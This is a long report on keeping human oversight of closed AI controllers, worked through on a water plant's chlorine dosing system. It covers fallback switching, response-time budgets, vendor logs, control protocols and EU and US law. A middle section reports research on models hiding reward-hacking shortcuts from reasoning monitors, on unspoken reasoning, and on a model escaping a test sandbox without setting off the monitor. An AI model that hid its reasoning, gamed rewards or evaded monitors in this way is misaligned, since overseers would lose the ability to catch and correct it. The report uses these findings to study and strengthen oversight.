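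This suits AI controllers because engineers have no mathematical model of their behaviour and can only test them statistically, as Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*, explain. At the water plant, it would work as follows:

1. The AI controller proposes a dose.
2. A monitor measures the flow and chlorine, then predicts the effect of the proposed dose.
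3. A switching rule checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the water within its limits after that dose. If so, the dose goes to the pump.
4. If not, the fallback controller takes over. It could simply multiply the flow by a fixed dose of 2 milligrams per litre.
5. The AI gets control back once the process is well within its limits, so that control does not keep switching back and forth.

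The fallback only has to keep the process safe. It does not have to match the AI's abilities, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. But *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

The rule must act while recovery is still possible, which may be well before the process reaches a limit. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested this on a wheeled robot that had to stay within one metre of a path. They made the main controller fail repeatedly and varied how far ahead the monitor looked, using nine set-ups that combined three arrangements of fallback controllers with three path curvatures.

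| How far ahead the monitor looked | Set-ups that broke the one-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 9 of 9 | 11.44 metres |
| 0.25 seconds | 9 of 9 | 2.31 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | 2 of 9 | 1.11 metres |
| 0.75 seconds | 0 of 9 | 0.68 metres |

In an idealised simulation, looking 0.05 seconds ahead had been enough in all 4,000 runs. The simulation used the same simplified equations as the switching rule, and the real robot did not follow them exactly. The plant's estimate of chlorine loss is also approximate, so its switching rule would need a safety margin too.

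A larger margin makes the fallback take over sooner, so the operator gets less benefit from the AI. The robot's monitor also switched unnecessarily at least once, when the software recalculated the route. But when Jäger and colleagues let a neural network drive on an urban track in three runs, the fallback took over only about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path.

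A full takeover can be disruptive. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a paper on protecting an F-16 jet, describes growing interest in systems that adjust unsafe commands instead. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that these systems change the control signal gradually. Jäger and colleagues object that such systems can turn on and off rapidly near a safety limit, which wears out equipment.

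### When nobody can prove the fallback safe

In the original Simplex design, engineers have to prove in advance that the fallback controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement with a design that uses no internal information about either controller.

For each command the AI proposes, the fallback controller plans further commands that should leave the system safe indefinitely. A decision module then simulates the whole sequence, starting with the AI's command. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and carries out the AI's command. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last sequence it stored.

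At the plant, such a sequence might set the proposed dose for one minute, return to 2 milligrams per litre for five minutes, then close the outlet and stop the pump. Closing the outlet is safe only while the town has enough stored water.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that this design keeps the system safe if it starts with a safe sequence and the decision module accepts only safe ones. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks flying on their own caused a collision, but with the design in place the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the aircraft or plant. If the model of the water plant underestimates how much chlorine remains in the pipe, the decision module could approve an overdose.

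### What an operator can add to a closed device

An operator can build most of a Simplex system around a closed device, but the switch needs access to the device's output path.

| Part | Can the operator add it? |
|---|---|
| Untrusted AI controller | Already there, and needs no changes |
| Monitor | Yes, if it can measure the process |
| Fallback controller | Yes, if it has its own sensor signals |
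| Switching rule | Yes, if the operator knows the safety limits and how the process responds |
| Switch | Only if commands leave the sealed case on a path the operator controls |

The dosing controller sends its commands over the plant's own network, so the plant can add the switch. A hospital using GI Genius, the device that marks possible polyps, could similarly add a video switch that shows the endoscope's original picture. If a vehicle's AI and brakes share a sealed unit, the operator cannot put a switch between them, but it could still call the driver or take the vehicle out of service.

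### Keeping the protection independent

Safety engineers keep protective equipment separate from the normal controller so that one fault cannot disable both. Suppose the dosing controller commands a dangerous overdose once every 10 years, and the protective layer fails to respond 1 time in 100. If their failures are independent, an overdose gets through about once every 1,000 years. If one in ten of the controller's failures also disables the protective layer, an overdose gets through about once every 92 years.

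A shared sensor that reads low could have this effect, because it would mislead both the AI and the monitor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that identical copies of a system can also share design faults, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces this risk.

The protective layer also needs its own means of stopping the hazard. If a pump does not respond to commands, as happened with the acid pump in Urbina and colleagues' experiment, the layer needs a separate valve or power relay, because sending the pump more commands through a gateway would not help. CISA also recommends separating safety systems from control systems on the network, so that an intruder who reaches one cannot easily reach the other.

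### Whether there is enough time

An intervention prevents harm only if:

detection delay + decision time + actuation time < time to unsafe water

Suppose the plant has a valve that can divert water into a holding tank before it reaches the first customer. At the usual flow, water reaches the valve 45 minutes after leaving the pump. The chlorine sensor is 20 minutes from the pump and detects a doubled dose within about 21 minutes. An engineer on site needs 10 minutes to check the alarm and decide, and the valve takes 3 minutes to move.

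| Situation | Detection | Decision | Actuation | Total | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on site | 21 min | 10 min | 3 min | 34 min | 45 min | Passes |
| Engineer drives in at night | 21 min | 30 min | 3 min | 54 min | 45 min | Fails |
| Engineer on site, flow doubled | 11 min | 10 min | 3 min | 24 min | 22.5 min | Fails |
| Night, monitor reads pump commands | 1 min | 30 min | 3 min | 34 min | 45 min | Passes |
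| Night, valve closes automatically | 21 min | 0 min | 3 min | 24 min | 45 min | Passes |

In the first night-time case, 75 cubic metres of overdosed water pass the valve before it moves. Doubling the flow makes the daytime arrangement fail because the water travels twice as fast. A controller that wrongly raises the dose as the flow increases would therefore overdose the water when staff have the least time to respond.

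Stopping the pump would not be enough in any of these cases. By the time the daytime engineer decides to act, 31 minutes after the overdose began, about 258 cubic metres of overdosed water are already in the pipe.

The plant could gain time by reading the pump commands, although it could not detect a faulty pump this way. It could also lower the alarm threshold, but this would cause more false alarms.

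An inline gateway can block a bad command before any chlorine reaches the water, but it must finish in time for the next control step. Belter and Głąbowski express this as:

AI's decision time + checking time + enforcement time ≤ time allowed for one control cycle

In the telecommunications systems they discuss, the faster control cycles last between 10 milliseconds and one second. Jäger and colleagues' robot had a 50-millisecond cycle, and its monitor needed 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The dosing controller sets a dose about once a minute, so even a slow gateway would have plenty of time.

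### When a safeguard causes harm

An inline gateway is a new point of failure. If it crashes, it can either block every command or let them all through unchecked. For the dosing controller, handing over to the fallback controller is probably better than either, provided the switch still works without the gateway. If the plant has no fallback, it could use a bypass that lets commands through and alerts the staff. CISA warns that poorly targeted blocking can interfere with safety-critical processes, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre says that a badly installed data diode can disrupt operations.

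False trips also do harm. After a storm, 3 milligrams per litre may be the right dose, and a safeguard that reduced it to 2 could leave microbes alive. The monitor with 86 false alarms a day would be intolerable if each one stopped the pump.

Aircraft designers face the same problem with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) requires such a system to avoid unnecessary interventions and to "do no harm". According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), the system intervenes only after a human pilot would have acted, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. A water plant cannot always wait that long, but its response can depend on the evidence. The monitor could alert an engineer to an unusual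 dose and switch automatically to the fallback controller if a dose exceeds the safety limit.

The engineer would also need to know why the safeguard acted. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of AI advice for industry, uses an independent evaluator that explains the first check a proposed action failed. A gateway could record the same information.

### Running the plant by hand

Staff who rarely dose chlorine manually may lose the skill, so a plan that relies on manual control could fail when they need it. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* advises operators to practise manual control and routinely test their standby systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that CISA also wants critical services to be able to run safely in isolation for weeks or months.

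Drills take time and risk mistakes, but they let the plant measure its response time. If the on-site engineer takes 25 minutes to respond in a drill instead of the assumed 10, the total rises to 49 minutes, and the daytime case also fails.

### Devices that need their vendor

Some products stop working when they are disconnected from their vendor. For example, a clinic that blocks the connection used by IDx-DR, an eye-screening system, gets no results. Other devices may lose only updates or remote support.

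Some dependencies are harder to see. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists services that provide the time, look up network names and issue the digital certificates that systems use to identify each other. A controller could therefore run normally for days after disconnection, then fail when a certificate expires. The Centre recommends periodically isolating all vital systems together, because testing only some of them can miss dependencies.

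The water plant could block the vendor link during a planned trial, with staff and the fallback controller ready to take over. If the doses immediately stopped changing, the model might be running on the vendor's servers. If they continued normally, the plant would know only that the controller can work without the link for the length of the trial. The plant should also ask the vendor about licence checks and expiry dates, and could negotiate a contractual right to switch off the AI features and keep basic control of the pump.

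## Oversight methods that need reasoning, activations or logs

All the water plant's safeguards so far work from outside the dosing controller. Companies that build and run advanced AI models can usually see more of what happens inside their systems. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses *monitorability* to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The operator of a closed device cannot get most of that other evidence.

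### Five methods and the access they need

Many language models now write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought* before they act or answer. A *reasoning monitor* is a program, often itself a language model, that reads this text and flags suspicious passages. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one advanced AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning.

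*Activations* are the numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network while it runs. An activation probe is a small classifier that checks them for warning signs. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a study based partly on interviews with 25 experts, reports that developers have started using simple probes in some products. More advanced methods of this kind are not yet mature enough for broad use where safety is critical.

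The other methods focus on the AI's actions. Reviewers can read a log of what the AI did, or a trusted model can examine each proposed action and block the bad ones. A company can also pause the AI, or rerun a step to see whether it makes the same choice.

| Method | Access it assumes | Model on the device | Model in the vendor's cloud | Locked computer on the premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading written reasoning | The text the model writes before it acts | Nothing, and a small control model writes none | Nothing, because any reasoning stays in the data centre | Nothing, unless the vendor displays it |
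| Probing activations | The network's internal values, with labelled examples | At most a crude trace in the power draw | Nothing | At most a crude trace in the power draw |
| Reviewing a log of actions | A complete record | Pump commands, or a scanner's finished images | The images a clinic sends and the results it gets | The video going in and coming out |
| Approval by a trusted model | Sight of each action before it takes effect, and the power to refuse it | A gateway, if commands leave the case | Staff can hold a result before using it | A switch can remove the AI's markings, but live video leaves little time to check them |
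| Pausing or rerunning a step | A saved state and a copy of the model | The plant can hold the last dose but cannot rerun the model | The clinic can submit the same images again | The hospital can replay recorded video between procedures |

The two methods that look inside the model are almost entirely unavailable in all three arrangements. Rerunning is most feasible in the cloud, which is otherwise the hardest arrangement to observe. If the vendor permits it, a clinic could submit the same retinal images every month and have some chance of noticing an unannounced change of model. The plant cannot safely do the same with the dosing controller.

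### What written reasoning adds

An *action-only monitor* tracks what an AI does without access to its reasoning or internal state. Most operators of closed devices can use only this kind. Comparing it with a reasoning monitor on the same tasks gives a rough idea of what these operators lose without access to the AI's reasoning.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang made this comparison with two small reasoning models in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026). They gave the models questions with and without an added cue, and a monitor had to decide whether the cue had influenced the answer. In five tasks the cue was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three it was an extra condition for the model to take into account.

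The score accounts for questions the model would have answered correctly without the cue. Suppose the model succeeds 40% of the time without the cue and 80% with it. At least half of its successes with the cue are due to the cue, so a perfect monitor should flag at least 50% of them. A monitor that flags 30% of them scores 30/50, or 60%. Scores cannot exceed 100%.

These are the averages for the larger model, with 2.6 billion parameters, at its default setting:

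| What the monitor read | Extra condition (three tasks) | Correct answer supplied (five tasks) | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 86.2% | 5.7% | 35.9% |
| Reasoning only | 99.4% | 55.8% | 72.2% |
| All messages | 99.8% | 59.6% | 74.7% |

Access to the model's reasoning doubled the monitor's overall score, but results differed greatly between the two kinds of task. An action-only monitor can find evidence of an extra condition because the condition tends to change the answer, but a correct guess usually leaves no such evidence. A model that solves a logic puzzle gives the same answer as one that copies the user's solution, so a better action-only monitor would have no more evidence to use.

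The score ignores false alarms. It counts flags only on successful answers where the cue was present, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. The figures therefore show how much evidence each source contains, rather than how well a monitor would perform in daily use.

Reasoning also becomes less useful if a model can do hard work without writing it down. OpenAI tests its models with reasoning-only and action-only monitors, among others. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a comparison in which Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor had the full context. However,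 OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the concern rests largely on tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's general alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that several of the properties that make AI monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The report puts the limit for earlier models at about six minutes.

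Action-only monitoring also weakened. The researchers asked models to break out of a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it still refused in 64% of all runs. If it attempted an escape in all the others, about 16% of its runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly every attempt that required the most complicated actions.

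*Loss of Oversight* describes action-only monitoring as a minimum. It works for tasks where a harmful action is obviously incriminating, but is not enough on its own.

### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

Reasoning is informative partly because developers usually don't try to shape it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that training rewards a model for its final answer and does not directly supervise the text before it. The reasoning may therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

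Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that did put pressure on the reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, the model's use of words associated with taking shortcuts to get a high score fell by 61%. But signs of such shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

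About 11 of every 100 shortcuts at the start were silent. If the signs in the solutions accurately reflect the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and about 46 of those were silent, roughly four times as many as before. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. One small run cannot show how large the effect would be in another model.

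The result matters to operators because some vendors may offer devices that explain their decisions. If a vendor trained its device to give explanations that reassure customers, those explanations could be poor evidence of how the device works. The same concern gives developers a reason to keep reasoning private. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) declines to recommend publishing it, so that developers do not feel pressure to make it more presentable. An operator might therefore be denied the reasoning even when the device's model produces it.

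### Why a pump controller is different

These experiments used language models, many of them working as agents that write and run code, so the results may not apply to the small model in the dosing controller.

Written reasoning is useful for monitoring language models because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, standard designs cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing the intermediate steps. A model that turns two sensor readings into a dose may need only one short calculation. It writes no reasoning, so the plant loses none when the device is closed.

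The dosing controller's actions are also much simpler than a coding agent's. A coding agent can run thousands of commands, many of them harmless in one setting and destructive in another, and a reviewer may need to know why the agent chose one. The dosing controller sends a single number, which the plant can check against a safety limit without knowing why the controller chose it. For an overdose above that limit, an action-only monitor at the plant could do far better than the 35.9% average in the experiment.

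It would do no better with a dose that is right for the wrong reason. The controller that raises the dose whenever the flow rises is like the language model that copies a correct guess. The controller has no reasoning text, so without a winter flushing test, the plant would need to probe the controller's internal state to find the problem in time.

The findings about agents are much more relevant if the vendor's server passes the plant's data to a large language model, though the plant's operators might not know that it does.

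### Logs that the vendor writes

Some closed devices keep their own logs, which the vendor may agree to share after an incident. These logs are useful evidence, but the vendor's software determines what they contain, and the vendor often holds the only copy.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence from an AI system by how quickly it disappears. The values in a chip's working memory may last less than one request. The exact input the model received is usually lost too, unless it was recorded. Weights and training data last longest, but they normally stay with the developer. As a result, the evidence that could best explain a fault is often the hardest for the affected party to obtain.

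At the water plant, the values that produced the four o'clock dose may be gone a minute later. The vendor's log might record the dose and a status code but omit the readings, the model version or any remote session, so even an accurate entry could lack information an investigator needs.

The plant can check some entries against its own records:

| Entry in the vendor's log | Outside record | What the plant can check |
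|---|---|---|
| The controller requested 1,000 grams an hour at 04:00 | Copied network traffic | The value and the time |
| The chlorine reading was 1.8 | A split sensor signal and a water sample | Whether the controller received 1.8, and whether 1.8 was true |
| The vendor did not connect overnight | Traffic metadata | Whether a connection took place on the monitored cable, but not what it did |
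| The device was running version 3.2 | None | Nothing directly, though a sudden change in behaviour would be a reason to ask |
| The dose rose because of dirtier water | A water-quality measurement | Whether the water was dirtier, but not whether that was the reason |

Missing entries are easier to find than false reasons. If the controller sets a dose every minute, a day's log should contain 1,440 commands. A log with 1,437 is missing three, and the plant's own recording can show what the controller sent at those times. The clocks used for the log and the recording need to agree, because an error of 90 seconds would pair each log entry with the wrong command. In the smart-speaker experiment, a similar comparison found four activations missing from the vendors' records.

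Benavides v. Tesla shows why it matters who holds a device's data. In 2019 a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. By the plaintiffs' account, the car sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said it could not find the record. A specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer, and Tesla later located the copy on its servers. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence, but the company denied doing so deliberately. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and the driver two-thirds. The verdict did not settle why the data had been so hard to obtain.

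A camera fitted by the car's owner would have recorded the road and the impact, but not what the Autopilot software had detected or the commands it sent to the controls. Anyone who needed that information had to get it from the maker or recover it from the hardware, which most operators could not do. The water plant is better placed, provided it was already recording the commands on its own network.

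### A monitor inside the chip

A vendor could also let an operator benefit from internal signals without revealing the model. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a monitor for AI chips in equipment such as industrial sensors and medical devices. The monitor is meant to catch failures in which the AI's answers still look normal, for example after an electrical fault has changed some of the stored weights.

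TERMon takes eight measurements for each decision. Two are properties of the input, such as its average value. Three come from layers inside the network, including the largest activation in one layer. The last three describe the model's confidence, such as the gap between its two most likely answers.

Engineers first run an undamaged model on normal inputs and record the usual range of each measurement for each possible answer, excluding the highest 0.0625% and the lowest 0.0625% of values. Each of the eight measurements has two cutoffs, so this should flag no more than about 1% of normal decisions. In use, the monitor flags a decision if any measurement falls outside its range for the answer the model gave. It raises an alarm when at least two of the last three decisions were flagged.

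Sateesan and Dushku tested this on a small network that sorts photographs into ten categories. They flipped random bits in its weights to make 18 damaged copies. Eight still worked as well as the original, and TERMon flagged 1.0% to 1.1% of their decisions. The other ten lost 49.6 to 73.7 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged 66.5% to 100% of their decisions. Comparing a hash of the stored weights with the original's would have flagged all 18 copies, including the eight whose performance was unaffected.

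Every copy in this test either worked normally or failed badly, so the results do not show whether TERMon would detect a slightly degraded model. The 18 copies also came from only three sequences of increasing damage, so they amount to fewer than 18 independent tests. TERMon did poorly when the weights were intact but the input was unusual. It flagged only 13.6% of photographs of house numbers, which the network had never learned to recognise, and at most 16.1% of images that the researchers had altered to fool it.

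A healthy model had about a 1 in 3,100 chance of triggering an alarm in any group of three decisions, which at one dose a minute means a false alarm roughly every two days. Requiring flags on four of the last six decisions would reduce this to one false alarm in 9.2 million decisions, or one in more than 17 years. This rule would still have a 93.6% chance of catching the least obvious of the serious failures within 12 minutes. Both calculations assume that flags are independent, which is doubtful for doses a minute apart.

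The plant could not add TERMon to the dosing controller. The plant could calculate the two input measurements from split sensor signals, but damaged weights show up mainly as unusually large activations, which never leave the chip. The confidence measurements would also need replacing, since the controller produces a dose rather than a category. Like any method that relies on a learned baseline, TERMon would also miss a bad rule that the controller had followed from the start.

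However, the prototype can send its alarm through a pin on the chip to a separate safety controller. A vendor could therefore seal the model completely and still give the plant one wire for warnings. The overhead seems modest. The monitor used about 7% of the logic on a small programmable chip and took two clock cycles to reach a decision once it had the measurements. In the current version, software on the processor calculates those measurements, so a software fault could cause the monitor to reach the wrong decision. Sateesan and Dushku propose moving the calculation into hardware too.

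### What control protocols assume

A *control protocol* is a set procedure for using an AI that might misbehave, so that people or software catch or block its harmful actions. Such protocols are needed, according to UK AISI's *Empirical Investigations Into AI Monitoring and Red Teaming*, because current alignment methods cannot ensure that increasingly capable systems act safely. Developers therefore also restrict what an AI can do and use other models to oversee it. At the water plant, a trusted model might score every proposed dose. A gateway would block the worst, and an engineer would review a random sample of the others.

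Such procedures usually depend on operators knowing which model they are using. A developer can test the protocol on the model it plans to deploy, but the vendor of a closed device may replace the model without warning. If the dosing controller got an update every 30 days, and the plant needed three days to notice the change and 14 to repeat its tests, the plant would be running a tested version for only 13 days in every 30.

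A protocol also needs a complete record of actions. A company that gives an agent a fixed set of tools can log every use of them, but a closed device may have a modem or an internal connection that the operator does not monitor. If a monitor catches 95% of the bad actions that cross the monitored network, but one in five bad actions takes another route, it catches 76% of bad actions overall.

This problem is smaller when every route to a harm passes through one point. Chlorine from the dosing system can reach the water only through the pump, so a meter on the chlorine line can detect an overdose whether it results from a command from the model, a remote command from the vendor or a fault in the pump. The plant can do this without a record of everything the controller does, but it would need that record to rule out other harms, such as the controller sending confidential data over a hidden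 radio link.

The last requirement is the ability to block an action before it takes effect. The plant's operator can do this by installing a gateway, but the operator of a vehicle with a sealed braking unit cannot. With GI Genius, delaying live video while a trusted model checks each frame could endanger the patient.

The harmful step in the MRI scanner may be over before the hospital sees anything. If staff suspect from other evidence that the image is missing a lesion, they could rescan the patient with the AI feature off, provided the scanner allows it.

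## What operators can demand by contract and law

A hospital can rescan a patient without AI only if the scanner's vendor provided a way to turn the AI off. Operators of closed devices can get some of this control by contract, and the law gives them a little more.

### The December 2025 guidance

CISA wrote its *Principles* with Australia's cyber centre and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The *Principles* advise operators of critical infrastructure to check whether an established technology would do the job before buying AI. If they choose AI, they should limit its active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. The *Principles* also state that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

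The agencies want operators to demand several things from vendors:

- details of any AI in the product, including where the model runs
- a warning if the vendor discovers that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action
- limits on how the vendor uses the operator's data
- the ability to work on the premises without a constant internet connection, if the vendor can offer it
- conditions for switching AI features on or off, with the operator in control

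Once the AI is running, the operator should log its inputs and outputs, and record its decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. The operator should keep a "known good state", or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff know when to restore a system from backup. If the AI's performance falls below a set level, the process should revert to ordinary automation or manual control. The agencies encourage operators to explore tools that explain AI decisions, but say it is an open question whether these are adequate for OT.

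All of this is voluntary. The guidance creates no duties for operators or vendors, and much of it is hard to apply to a device that is already installed:

| Recommendation | Can the water plant do it with its existing dosing controller? |
|---|---|
| List all AI components | Partly, because only the vendor knows everything inside the case |
| Log inputs and outputs | Yes for sensor readings and pump commands, but not for the encrypted vendor link |
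| Keep a known good state | It can set safe limits, but has no copy of the software to restore |
| Revert to ordinary control | Yes, if it adds a fallback controller |
| Test the AI away from the live process | Only with a second controller |
| Get details and warnings from the vendor | Only if the vendor agrees |
| Switch off AI features | Only if the controller has such a setting |

The plant can therefore do most of the monitoring itself, but it needs the vendor's help to find out what is in the device or to change it.

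### Terms worth negotiating

An operator has the most influence over a vendor before it buys a device, and some when it renews a service contract or pays for an upgrade. CISA and its partners point out that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing. A contract that only requires the vendor to "follow AI standards" may therefore leave out what a water plant needs.

The plant could add three terms to the agencies' list. The vendor would give 14 days' notice of each update, state its version number, and allow the plant to postpone it. It would supply a log of the readings, dose and model version for every decision, copied daily to the plant's own storage. It would also keep old model versions, so that somebody could replay a disputed decision.

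In the earlier example of monthly updates, the plant ran a tested version for only 13 days in every 30. If the vendor announced each update on the day of installation, that would rise to 16 days, because the plant had needed three days to notice the change. With 14 days' notice and a spare controller to test, the plant could run a tested version all the time.

The log would still come from the vendor's software, so the plant should keep its own recordings for comparison. A small water company may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. Several companies could negotiate together, or at least ask every bidder the same questions and treat a refusal to answer as a reason to choose another product.

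### What the law provides

Five sets of rules could affect the operator of a closed device. None of them gives it access to a model's weights or activations.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 | What they reveal about the AI | Older equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Logging and operators' duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Logs of the AI's operation, if the operator controls them | Mostly exempt until the design changes significantly |
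| EU Data Act | In force since September 2025 | Product data, such as sensor readings | Covered, for data the vendor can readily obtain |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most duties start in December 2027 | Security records | Mostly exempt until someone substantially modifies it |
| US grid standard CIP-015 | Enforceable from October 2028 | Network data that the operator collects | No exemption for age |
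| FDA rules and guidance | Incident reporting is compulsory, but guidance on monitoring AI is not binding | Nothing directly | Incident reporting applies whatever the device's age |

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging rules cover only "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Except for some biometric systems, the article does not list what each record must contain. A vendor could therefore log faults and version changes but leave out the readings behind each decision.

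The 2026 paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough when people and AI work together. Many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what, and these logs do not record that confusion.

Article 13 requires the vendor's instructions to state the system's expected accuracy and any planned changes to the system. Where relevant, they must also describe how the operator can collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 26 requires the operator to monitor the system according to those instructions and to keep its logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the dosing controller's logs exist only on the vendor's server, the plant has no duty to keep them, and this article gives it no right to see them.

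If an operator has reason to think the system presents a risk, *Article 26* also requires it to suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. A water plant without a fallback controller would have to interrupt disinfection to suspend use.

Article 72 requires vendors to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. Some of that data may come from operators, but the article does not require vendors to share the analysis with them.

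### Later dates and exempt equipment

None of the logging duties applies yet. They were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone *Article 72*, but that article covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the rules that classify them apply.

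Equipment already on the market is mostly exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so it can include units that the vendor has not yet built. If a vendor first sells a dosing controller model in November 2027, a plant could buy an identical one in 2031 and run it until 2046 without the Act ever requiring the controller to keep a log. Vendors also have a reason to keep updates small, because an update that significantly changed the design would end the exemption. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which might help a city-run water plant.

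It is also unclear whether the dosing controller is high-risk. Annex III, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers AI intended as a "safety component" in the supply of water. The European Union's new definition includes components whose failure endangers people, which seems to fit the controller. But under the same amendment, AI intended solely for automation or better performance has no safety function, and a vendor might describe the controller that way. Recital 55 of the original Act also describes safety components as not necessary for the infrastructure to function, whereas a water plant cannot operate properly without dosing. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the Commission interprets the category narrowly in its draft guidelines. The plant should ask the vendor to state the controller's classification in writing.

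AI in machinery, such as factory robots, now falls mainly under separate machinery law. The Commission must add to that law requirements equivalent to the AI Act's, including logging and monitoring after sale, to apply by 2 August 2028. The list of articles the Commission must reflect omits Article 26, so an operator's duty to keep logs may not carry over. For medical devices, the Commission can limit the Act's logging requirement where existing law gives equal protection.

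### Product data and security records

The EU Data Act may be more useful to the water plant today. As adopted in 2023, it entitles the user of a connected product to the data the product generates, if the vendor can readily obtain that data. The vendor must provide the data free of charge and, where relevant and technically feasible, continuously. The plant cannot decrypt the traffic between the controller and its vendor, but it could ask the vendor for the sensor readings in that traffic.

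The Data Act gives operators a weaker right to data about the model's behaviour, because it generally excludes information that a company derives from the raw data with its own complex algorithms. A vendor might therefore provide the chlorine readings but refuse to provide the model's forecast of demand. The vendor can also require confidentiality measures to protect trade secrets, and can refuse access in exceptional cases. The Act covers older devices, but its separate duty to design products for easy data access applies only to those placed on the market after 12 September 2026.

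The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products that contain software, except medical devices and most road vehicles, which have their own rules. From 11 December 2027, products must be able to record relevant internal activity, including access to data or functions and changes to them, although users can opt out. An operator could use such a record to find out when somebody replaced an AI model, but not why the new model made a particular decision. Products already on the market by that date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. Vendors' duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents began on 11 September 2026 and covers older products too.

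The European Union's amendment confirms that a product meeting these security requirements can also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. Meeting them does not remove the Act's separate duty to keep logs.

### American rules for grids and medical devices

*CIP-015-1*, a reliability standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires monitoring inside the networks of the North American electricity grid. Operators must collect data on connections, devices and communications, use it to detect anomalies, and decide what to do about them. They must also protect the data from unauthorized deletion or changes. The standard covers systems with a high potential impact on the grid, and medium-impact systems that computers outside their protected network can reach.

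The rule does not exempt old equipment, though it may not cover a medium-impact system on an isolated serial line. Because the operator has to do the monitoring, the rule requires no changes to a closed device and gives its vendor no new duties.

However, the standard is designed to detect attacks and does not cover whether an AI makes good decisions. Operators are required to keep only the data relevant to anomalies, and they can delete it once they have dealt with the anomalies. If a controller's faulty commands looked normal, a company that kept only this minimum might have no recording of them when the harm appeared months later.

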